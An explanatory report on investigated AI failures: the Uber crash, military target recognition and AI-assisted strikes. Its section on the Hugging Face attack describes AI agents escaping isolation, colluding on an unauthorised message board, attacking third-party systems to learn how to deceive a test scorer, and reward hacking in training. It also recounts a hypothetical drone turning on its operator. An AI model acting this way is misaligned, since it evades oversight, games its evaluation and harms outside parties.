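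Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber's main safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

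According to the NTSB, the contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can't prevent a crash. It also left Volvo's systems on. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, the revised software would have saved her even with a distracted operator. But the claim came from Uber, which already knew the crash in detail.

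The NTSB firmly established the sequence of events and identified the engineering and supervision failures well enough for Uber to correct them. Herzberg had no part in the decision to test the car on that road, so her death was a negative externality of the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through a particular known weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. Most of the agents later involved used an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

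OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they escaped both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

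According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained the company's credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private user data and copied parts of it to public pages. In preparing the attack, they misused an account at another company and a third party's rented computer. The agents also compromised OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

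Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them, so that they could fool the scorer. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's data sets for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI still wrote in its August report that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the tasks better. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The agents had also worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer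 would check their records for cheating. They hoped that other runs of the test stored at Hugging Face would reveal how this check worked.

But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

Judgements about the agents' motives rely on their written reasoning, which was available to Wijk and colleagues in about 1,300 transcripts. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined it because it might help the other agents cheat. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, but here it matches what the agents did. They spent days working on ways to deceive the scorer before they attacked Hugging Face. Activity fell when the attack produced nothing that helped them deceive it, although many of the agents'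 runs had also ended by then.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, though Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

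The origin of this behaviour is less certain, because the independent investigation did not cover how it arose in training. OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools provided no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Probing of this kind became more common during at least one training run that contributed to the experimental model. Reward hacking in training is therefore a likely cause, consistent with the laboratory experiments, but OpenAI has not reported testing this by retraining the model without those rewards.

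Supervision failed as well. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal service as a message board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI blocked the weakness it knew of and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

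OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company's technical report adds that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and controls it uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If that result holds up, customers face a much lower risk than the incident might suggest. The lower risk to customers would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not a customer in the test and had no say in which safeguards OpenAI switched off.

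### Why investigated failures are unusually dramatic

Investigators find much that an experimenter would have to think of in advance. Someone testing a pedestrian classifier in a laboratory would have no reason to include a distracted operator or a disconnected emergency brake, but the NTSB needed both to explain Herzberg's death. Tests with impossible coding tasks had shown that agents cheat, but not what they would do with a way onto the internet and several days to use it. Investigations also record harm to real people and companies, which a benchmark can only represent as a score.

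Investigators' findings depend on their access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health, so they could change the objective and measure the effect. Tracing the Hugging Face attack to its origin would require similar access to training. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations that could link misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Companies have few reasons to permit one voluntarily, and armed forces have even fewer reasons to permit one into their own accidents.

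The cases that reach investigators are also a biased sample. A death on the road leads to an official inquiry, and a company whose servers are attacked looks for the intruder. When a model misses a case of sepsis, it leaves no comparable trace, because the patient was already ill and the doctors may never learn that the model should have warned them. Suppose a type of system causes 10 dramatic failures and 10,000 quiet ones, and investigators examine all the dramatic failures but only one in a thousand of the quiet ones. Half of the cases they examine will be dramatic, although only about one in a thousand of all failures is.

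The bias also affects which causes appear in reports. A car with a poor classifier usually has a working brake or an attentive operator, so its mistakes injure no one and nobody writes a report about them. Accidents tend to happen when several safeguards fail together, and the report will list failures of supervision even if the classifier made the same mistake every night.

The two medical investigations avoided much of this bias because the researchers started from the records of all the patients in their samples, including the many for whom nothing went wrong. They could calculate how often the alert missed sepsis and how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score. The Tempe and Hugging Face investigations started from harm that had already occurred, so researchers can't calculate a comparable rate from either.

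## Tests of military target recognition

Armed forces seldom publish tests of target-recognition software, which labels objects or people in sensor data as possible military targets. Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments on one old set of radar images. For software in military use, the public has only a handful of accuracy figures, mostly from journalists. The failures look similar in both cases, but only the radar experiments can show that a network relies on the background of an image.

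### Ten vehicles and the ground they stood on

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. It works at night and in bad weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the vehicle blocks the beam. The speckled echo from the surrounding ground is called clutter.

The standard collection of such pictures is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which Sandia National Laboratory gathered in the 1990s. In the usual test, a network must tell apart ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR and that accuracy on it has reached nearly 99%.

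The spurious cue arose because the collectors often imaged all the examples of one vehicle type on the same ground, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the vegetation change how it reflects radar, according to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The test pictures show similar scenes from an angle only two degrees lower than in the training pictures, so a network that had learned the ground instead of the vehicle could still pass.

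Peng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network on the clutter alone, without vehicles or shadows. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time. The clutter therefore contains a usable cue, but a network trained on whole pictures might not use it.

### Hiding parts of the picture

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR pictures and then blacked out parts of the test pictures. The table shows the network's accuracy for five of the ten vehicle types and for all ten together.

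| Vehicle | Whole picture | Vehicle hidden | Clutter hidden | Only clutter visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% | 70% |
| BRDM-2 armoured vehicle | 99% | 88% | 9% | 37% |
| ZIL truck | 97% | 97% | 34% | 97% |
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| ZSU air-defence vehicle | 99% | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 23% |

On average, removing the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the ZSU without any clutter, but it recognised the BTR-70 mostly by its clutter. The 97% for the ZIL truck may overstate how well the network recognises it, because Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may answer "ZIL" when it is uncertain.

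Blacking out a region also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar black area. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the region with values that resemble clutter instead.

### Measuring reliance on clutter

Li and colleagues wanted a single number for how much a network relies on clutter. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. Here the members are the three regions of the picture (vehicle, shadow and clutter), and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle type. The value of region i is

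φ(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every combination S of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and n is 3. The term v(S) is the network's score when the regions in S keep their original pixels and noise fills the rest.

For example, suppose restoring the clutter adds 3 to the score when the rest of the picture is noise, 4 when only the vehicle is visible, 2 when only the shadow is visible, and 6 when both are. The formula weights these gains by ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, so the clutter's value is 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 2 = 4. If the whole picture scores 12 and pure noise scores 0, the clutter accounts for a third of the score.

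Li and colleagues calculated these shares for eight networks, four of which appear here.

| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53% | 20% | 27% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 45% | 20% | 36% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 26% | 38% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27% | 23% | 50% | 98.2% |

Four of the eight networks relied more on the clutter than on the vehicle. A buyer choosing by test score would have picked ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest accuracy but also relied most on the clutter. A-ConvNet's relative reliance on the clutter rose early in training, as expected from the theory of simple cues.

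Li and colleagues also looked for the property of the clutter that the networks were using. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀(average brightness of vehicle / average brightness of clutter),

measured in decibels. A vehicle four times as bright as its surroundings has a ratio of about 12. Each vehicle type had a similar ratio in the training and test pictures, which made the ratio a clue to the type. The researchers rescaled the clutter so that every picture had a random ratio from the same narrow range, and the clutter's share of the score fell. The larger networks still relied on it, apparently by recognising its texture.

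The percentages are only approximate. Peng and colleagues also computed Shapley values, using a somewhat different score, and got 24% for A-ConvNet's clutter, while Li and colleagues got 36%. The region labelled clutter may also contain some legitimate information, because radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can leave traces beside the vehicle, and because the outlines that separate the regions don't always match the image.

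*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. When the researchers masked everything outside a central square, two networks were most accurate with the smallest square and got worse as more background remained. If the background were only a helpful clue on MSTAR's own test, accuracy should have risen, so background can evidently reduce a network's accuracy as well as improve it.

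### Swapping the background

Peng and colleagues ran the test closest to Pfungst's experiments with Clever Hans. They kept each vehicle and its shadow but replaced the background clutter with clutter the same radar had recorded elsewhere. They also tried a blank background. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Loss with other real clutter | Loss with blank background | Loss with other real clutter after retraining |
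|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 47.6 | 55.5 | 0.9 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.9 | 62.4 | 0.5 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 69.7 | 78.2 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 56.7 | 73.4 | 1.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 72.7 | 85.9 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 64.8 | 83.8 | 3.7 |

ShuffleNetV2 did no better than guessing when the background was blank. Even making the original clutter brighter or dimmer by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4, cut the networks' accuracy by between 24 and 73 points.

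For the retraining, Peng and colleagues paired each picture with a copy whose clutter was blanked out or replaced with random noise, and penalised the network when its internal features differed between the two. None of the retrained networks lost more than 1.3 points on the ordinary test. The vehicle and its shadow therefore contained nearly all the information the networks needed, but ordinary training had not made them rely on it.

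This is strong evidence of a shortcut, with two reservations. Cutting and pasting can leave a visible seam around the vehicle, which may account for part of the loss. Peng and colleagues also trained without the usual random rotations and added noise. Belloni and colleagues found that a network trained without such variations sometimes relied more on the background, so the losses may be larger than a carefully trained system would show. Even after the retraining, three of the networks still lost between 17 and 22 points when the clutter was 3 decibels stronger. The retraining also requires someone to outline the vehicle in every training picture.

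### MSTAR as a measure of readiness

In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Milligan (2026) argues that MSTAR is useful for learning how to build a classifier but poorly suited to judging whether one is ready for use. Every MSTAR image is the same size and shows one vehicle near the centre, with little clutter. Milligan's network scored 93% on MSTAR but 41% on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset in which vehicles may be off-centre and turned at different angles.

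The argument is sound, but the drop from 93% to 41% is weak support for it. Milligan calls the paper a work in progress, and its two results cover different sets of vehicles. The MSTAR result has seven classes and the other has ten, four of which are not among the seven, so a network trained on the seven could not have identified all ten. Milligan also attributes ATRNet-STAR to a 2020 report by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, but Liu and colleagues, who released it in 2025, say they built it at China's National University of Defense Technology.

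Centring also differs from clutter, because if every vehicle is in the middle of the picture, position can't help a network tell a tank from a truck. A network trained on such pictures may still fail on off-centre vehicles, even if it relies on the right features, because its training data included none.

Liu and colleagues' collection contains 194,324 pictures of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene. They found that methods with high scores on older data had trouble when the scene or viewing angle changed. This supports Milligan's conclusion. But the collection covers mainly civilian vehicles, as *SAR-GTR* (2025) notes, so it offers limited evidence about how well methods can tell one tank from another. Researchers are still working on the background problem, and a network that separates vehicle features from background features improved accuracy by 2%, according to *Feature Disentanglement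 Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025).

### Project Maven in the field

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended it to satellite images. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now combines many kinds of intelligence on one digital map. The accuracy figures below cover only the part that detects objects in images.

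In the most quoted comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. The figures come from a magazine story by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carried the story's opening on 29 February 2024. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said Maven's developers had struggled to test accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. The 84% may be one unit's estimate rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

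Most other figures come from Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (14 May 2026), mentions software that labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, trees as people. It also reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy there fell to 30% or lower.

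In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, according to Manson. They began to recover after the companies retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. An army may not have time for such retraining in the first days of a war.

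Manson's accounts of more recent work contain few numbers. The military began gathering images of Chinese vessels in 2023, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview from March, she said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the drones she had investigated. She also blamed late deliveries and the difficulty of installing software on many kinds of drone, problems unrelated to shortcuts.

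The software has sometimes detected what people missed. Shortly before one planned drone strike, an analyst needed 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. Supporters also argue that software can search far more territory than people can, leaving analysts to check what it finds. That argument depends on how many false detections the analysts have to check.

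### Why a fall from 70% to 30% doesn't prove a shortcut

A network that had learned to find vehicles partly by the look of desert ground would do badly in a jungle. Such a shortcut could explain the fall in the Philippines, and the MSTAR experiments show that shortcuts of this kind are possible, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

*Point, click, destroy* attributes the fall to people standing in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Manson's own account adds that the objects were different too. A network that relied only on the objects, as its designers intended, could still fail on types missing from its training data. Trees can also hide part of a vehicle, and snow can cover its outline, leaving any observer with less of the information needed to identify it. A tank without its turret lacks part of the feature the network was meant to use.

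The percentages are also ambiguous. A "success rate" could be the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its detections that are correct, and the second depends on how many objects there are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vehicles and raises one false alarm per square kilometre. In an area with three vehicles per square kilometre, it makes 2.4 correct detections for each false one, so 71% of its detections are correct. With one vehicle per two square kilometres, the same detector makes 0.4 correct detections for each false one, so 29% of its detections are correct.

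Even a detector that finds most targets can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. If there were one vehicle in each square kilometre and the software found 60% of the vehicles, only about one detection in eighteen would be correct.

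To find out whether the background caused the errors, testers would need pictures of familiar vehicles in the jungle and unfamiliar ones in the desert. If accuracy stayed high for familiar vehicles in the jungle, the unfamiliar vehicles would be the likelier cause. If it fell, testers would still have to rule out poor visibility, for example by pasting fully visible vehicles onto jungle backgrounds, as Peng and colleagues did with clutter. The recovery after retraining in Ukraine doesn't identify the cause, because the new images included both unfamiliar vehicles and unfamiliar backgrounds.

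### High confidence, disguises and a dogfight

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental algorithm for finding missiles. The algorithm had worked well on images from one sensor, which viewed a single missile at a slant. On images from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data for the poor performance.

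Accepting only detections with at least 80% confidence would have given an operator little protection against the software's errors, since it reported about the same confidence when it was wrong as when it was right. The test shows a failure under distribution shift but doesn't identify a shortcut, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once.

Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described a test with US Marines to the writer Paul Scharre, who published the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent several days training a detector on Marines walking around it, then challenged eight of them to approach it unnoticed. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted across the ground, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree.

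A human sentry would have noticed a cardboard box moving towards him. The detector had apparently learned how a walking person looks, which worked on the training days but failed once the Marines stopped walking normally. This fits the definition of a shortcut, although the evidence is an anecdote about one informal trial.

DARPA's simulated dogfights in August 2020 tested an agent rather than a detector. A program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight fights, as Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* recounts. But the simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and movement, which a pilot has to estimate. The program also won with head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

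The program followed the contest's rules, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But its score measured something narrower than skill in a real cockpit, where a pilot who flies head-on at another aircraft risks two lives. In the contest, no one's life was at risk.

The most widely repeated story about a military agent describes a test that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone assigned to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator for interfering and then cut the communications system. Many people, including reporters, thought he was describing a real simulation. According to Undark, Hamilton soon clarified that it was a thought experiment and that nobody had run it. He still called the outcome plausible, and an objective that rewards only destroyed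 missile sites would give no weight to the operator's life. Like the tank legend, the story illustrates a possible failure but isn't evidence that one occurred.

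## Strikes in which AI helped find the target

After an air strike, outsiders can usually learn more about who died than about the software that helped choose the target. Relatives can name the dead, and video or fragments can identify the weapon. But armed forces keep the software's inputs and outputs secret, so outsiders can't change a cue and run the system again, as Peng and colleagues did with radar images. Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from leaked documents, anonymous officials and journalists' books.

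The software's output is also only one factor in a strike. A commander can attack civilians after a correct detection, and a false detection harms nobody if an analyst rejects it.

### SKYNET

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. In May 2015, The Intercept published NSA slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked.

The software analysed records of which phones were in contact, when and where, rather than what people said. For each of about 55 million phones, it calculated some 80 properties, such as how often the phone travelled between cities, whether its owner kept swapping SIM cards, and whether it only received calls. It then scored how closely each phone's record resembled those of known couriers. To do this, it used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a chain of simple questions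 about these properties.

The NSA knew of very few couriers. Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, who analysed the slides for Ars Technica in 2016, describe a test with seven of them and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose owners the NSA assumed were innocent. The software trained on six of the couriers and then had to find the seventh.

With seven examples, a program can easily find meaningless patterns. Suppose each of the 80 properties was a yes-or-no trait that half the population had and that was unrelated to being a courier. The chance that all seven couriers would match on a given trait is 2 × (½)⁷, or 1 in 64. On average, the seven would match on 1.25 of the 80 traits by chance.

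Seven couriers are also too few for a useful test. The slides give results at a setting that missed about half of the couriers. If a program finds four out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find among other couriers runs from about 18% to 90%. If the seven worked for the same network, the test could not show whether the program would recognise a courier with different habits.

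One slide named Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants. Like a courier, a reporter who does this travels to places where militants live and talks to people who know them. The phone records contain the journeys and calls but not their purpose, which is what distinguishes a reporter from a courier. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

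The same slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and gave his number on a terrorist watch list. The software can't have produced that number, so the NSA had information about him besides the score, whether or not that information was correct.

The software may have learned a shortcut, because it gave a high score to a man whose known profession explains the behaviour it measured. This isn't proven, since nobody outside the NSA has been able to check which properties raised his score. The evidence linking the scores to any death is weaker still. Grothoff and Porup suggested that the programme might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The science writer Martin Robbins objected in the Guardian that the slides describe a search for couriers and don't show that anyone used the scores as a list of people to kill. Zaidan sued the US government over an alleged kill list,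 but a federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not plausibly shown that he was on one. The NSA has not publicly explained how it used the scores.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham about a system called Lavender. His account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They told him that Lavender scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

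Lavender learned from information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Abraham's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In wartime, many people lose their phones or flee their homes, so these cues may indicate militants less reliably than in peacetime.

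According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list had little or no connection to a militant group. This figure is rough, since the officers also said that the score needed to mark someone as a target changed over time. Lowering it would normally add more people who were wrongly marked.

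People made the remaining decisions. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army often bombed marked men at home and, in the first weeks, allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. A family could die because of this policy even if Lavender had identified the man correctly.

The errors the officers described have several causes. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. Relying on this spurious cue fits the definition of a shortcut. Other errors came from mistaken identity, as when a man shared a militant's name or used a phone that a militant had once owned. One source said that the training data counted some employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry as militants. If so, a program that marked similar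 employees was correctly following labels that were too broad.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from known ones. But he was talking about earlier operations, and he too said that people made the decisions.

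The public has neither the training data nor the scores, so the claim that Lavender relied on shortcuts depends on the officers' accounts. Six sources with similar experience are better evidence than one, but they can't show which cue raised a particular man's score.

### A vehicle near Barisha

Project Maven's software detects objects in images rather than scoring people by their behaviour. Namir Shabibi connects the software to an attack in Syria in *Maven's dawn* (2026), an article for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

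In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was travelling home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

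The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book, so the account of that role depends on her sources.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Shabibi does not report that it labelled the occupants as fighters, and a program that detects vehicles cannot tell whether the person inside is a farm worker or a militant. The commander made that judgement during a raid in which any approaching vehicle could seem threatening. A learned shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain the strike, although a record of Maven's output could change that conclusion if it contained a label such as "hostile".

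Better detection may have made the outcome worse. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the three men might have driven past. A test of detection accuracy would still count this case as a success, because it measures only whether the software found the vehicle.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of his article, gives these figures. The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

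| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The Intercept's title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), describes the order of events correctly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Maven caused the deaths. Shabibi doesn't claim this, and he names other factors. He writes that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that its role is almost impossible to establish.

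Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

The difference in how often strikes harmed civilians could be due to chance. About 9 of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the later ones (one in five). If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about three times in ten.

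Maven might have contributed to the increase in strikes, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Even without Maven, these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

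Later figures also suggest that policy strongly affects the number of strikes. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Joe Biden. The Pentagon kept and expanded Maven during Biden's presidency, yet strikes fell by more than three-quarters. Maven's availability can't explain that fall, though it may still have added some strikes in each period.

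The number of civilian deaths is disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي* ("What happened in Jamame"), citing the Guardian, reports that the US military's Africa Command has confirmed six in its years of operations there, while Airwars estimates up to 170 from 103 incidents.

Shabibi reports that Maven's first models trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the software's poor accuracy in new terrain is less likely to explain some of the harm there than it would be in most other places. The figures don't show whether Maven misidentified anyone, and correct detections could also have increased deaths if they led to more strikes near civilians.

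Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia. To test either claim, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which last updated its record on 8 October, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the local prosecutor lowered the Iranian toll from 168 to 156, including a foetus. Some early reports give higher numbers. In March, for example, The New York Times (2026)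 cited Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 people had died.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. In May, the head of US Central Command, which ran the operation, told Congress that the full investigation was nearly finished, as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported.

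The Pentagon had still not released the report in October. Officials intended to withhold it until at least after the elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Straits Times, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not stated the cause. The account below therefore relies mainly on anonymous officials and journalists' investigations.

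#### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gives the US military information about targets, still listed it as a military building. Central Command used that record to set the coordinates for the strike.

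The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

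The checks before the strike could have compensated for the old record, but they were rushed. Bloomberg's sources said that talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners a few days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the school's entry, and confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout. If they all relied on the same record, the repeated reviews added little protection.

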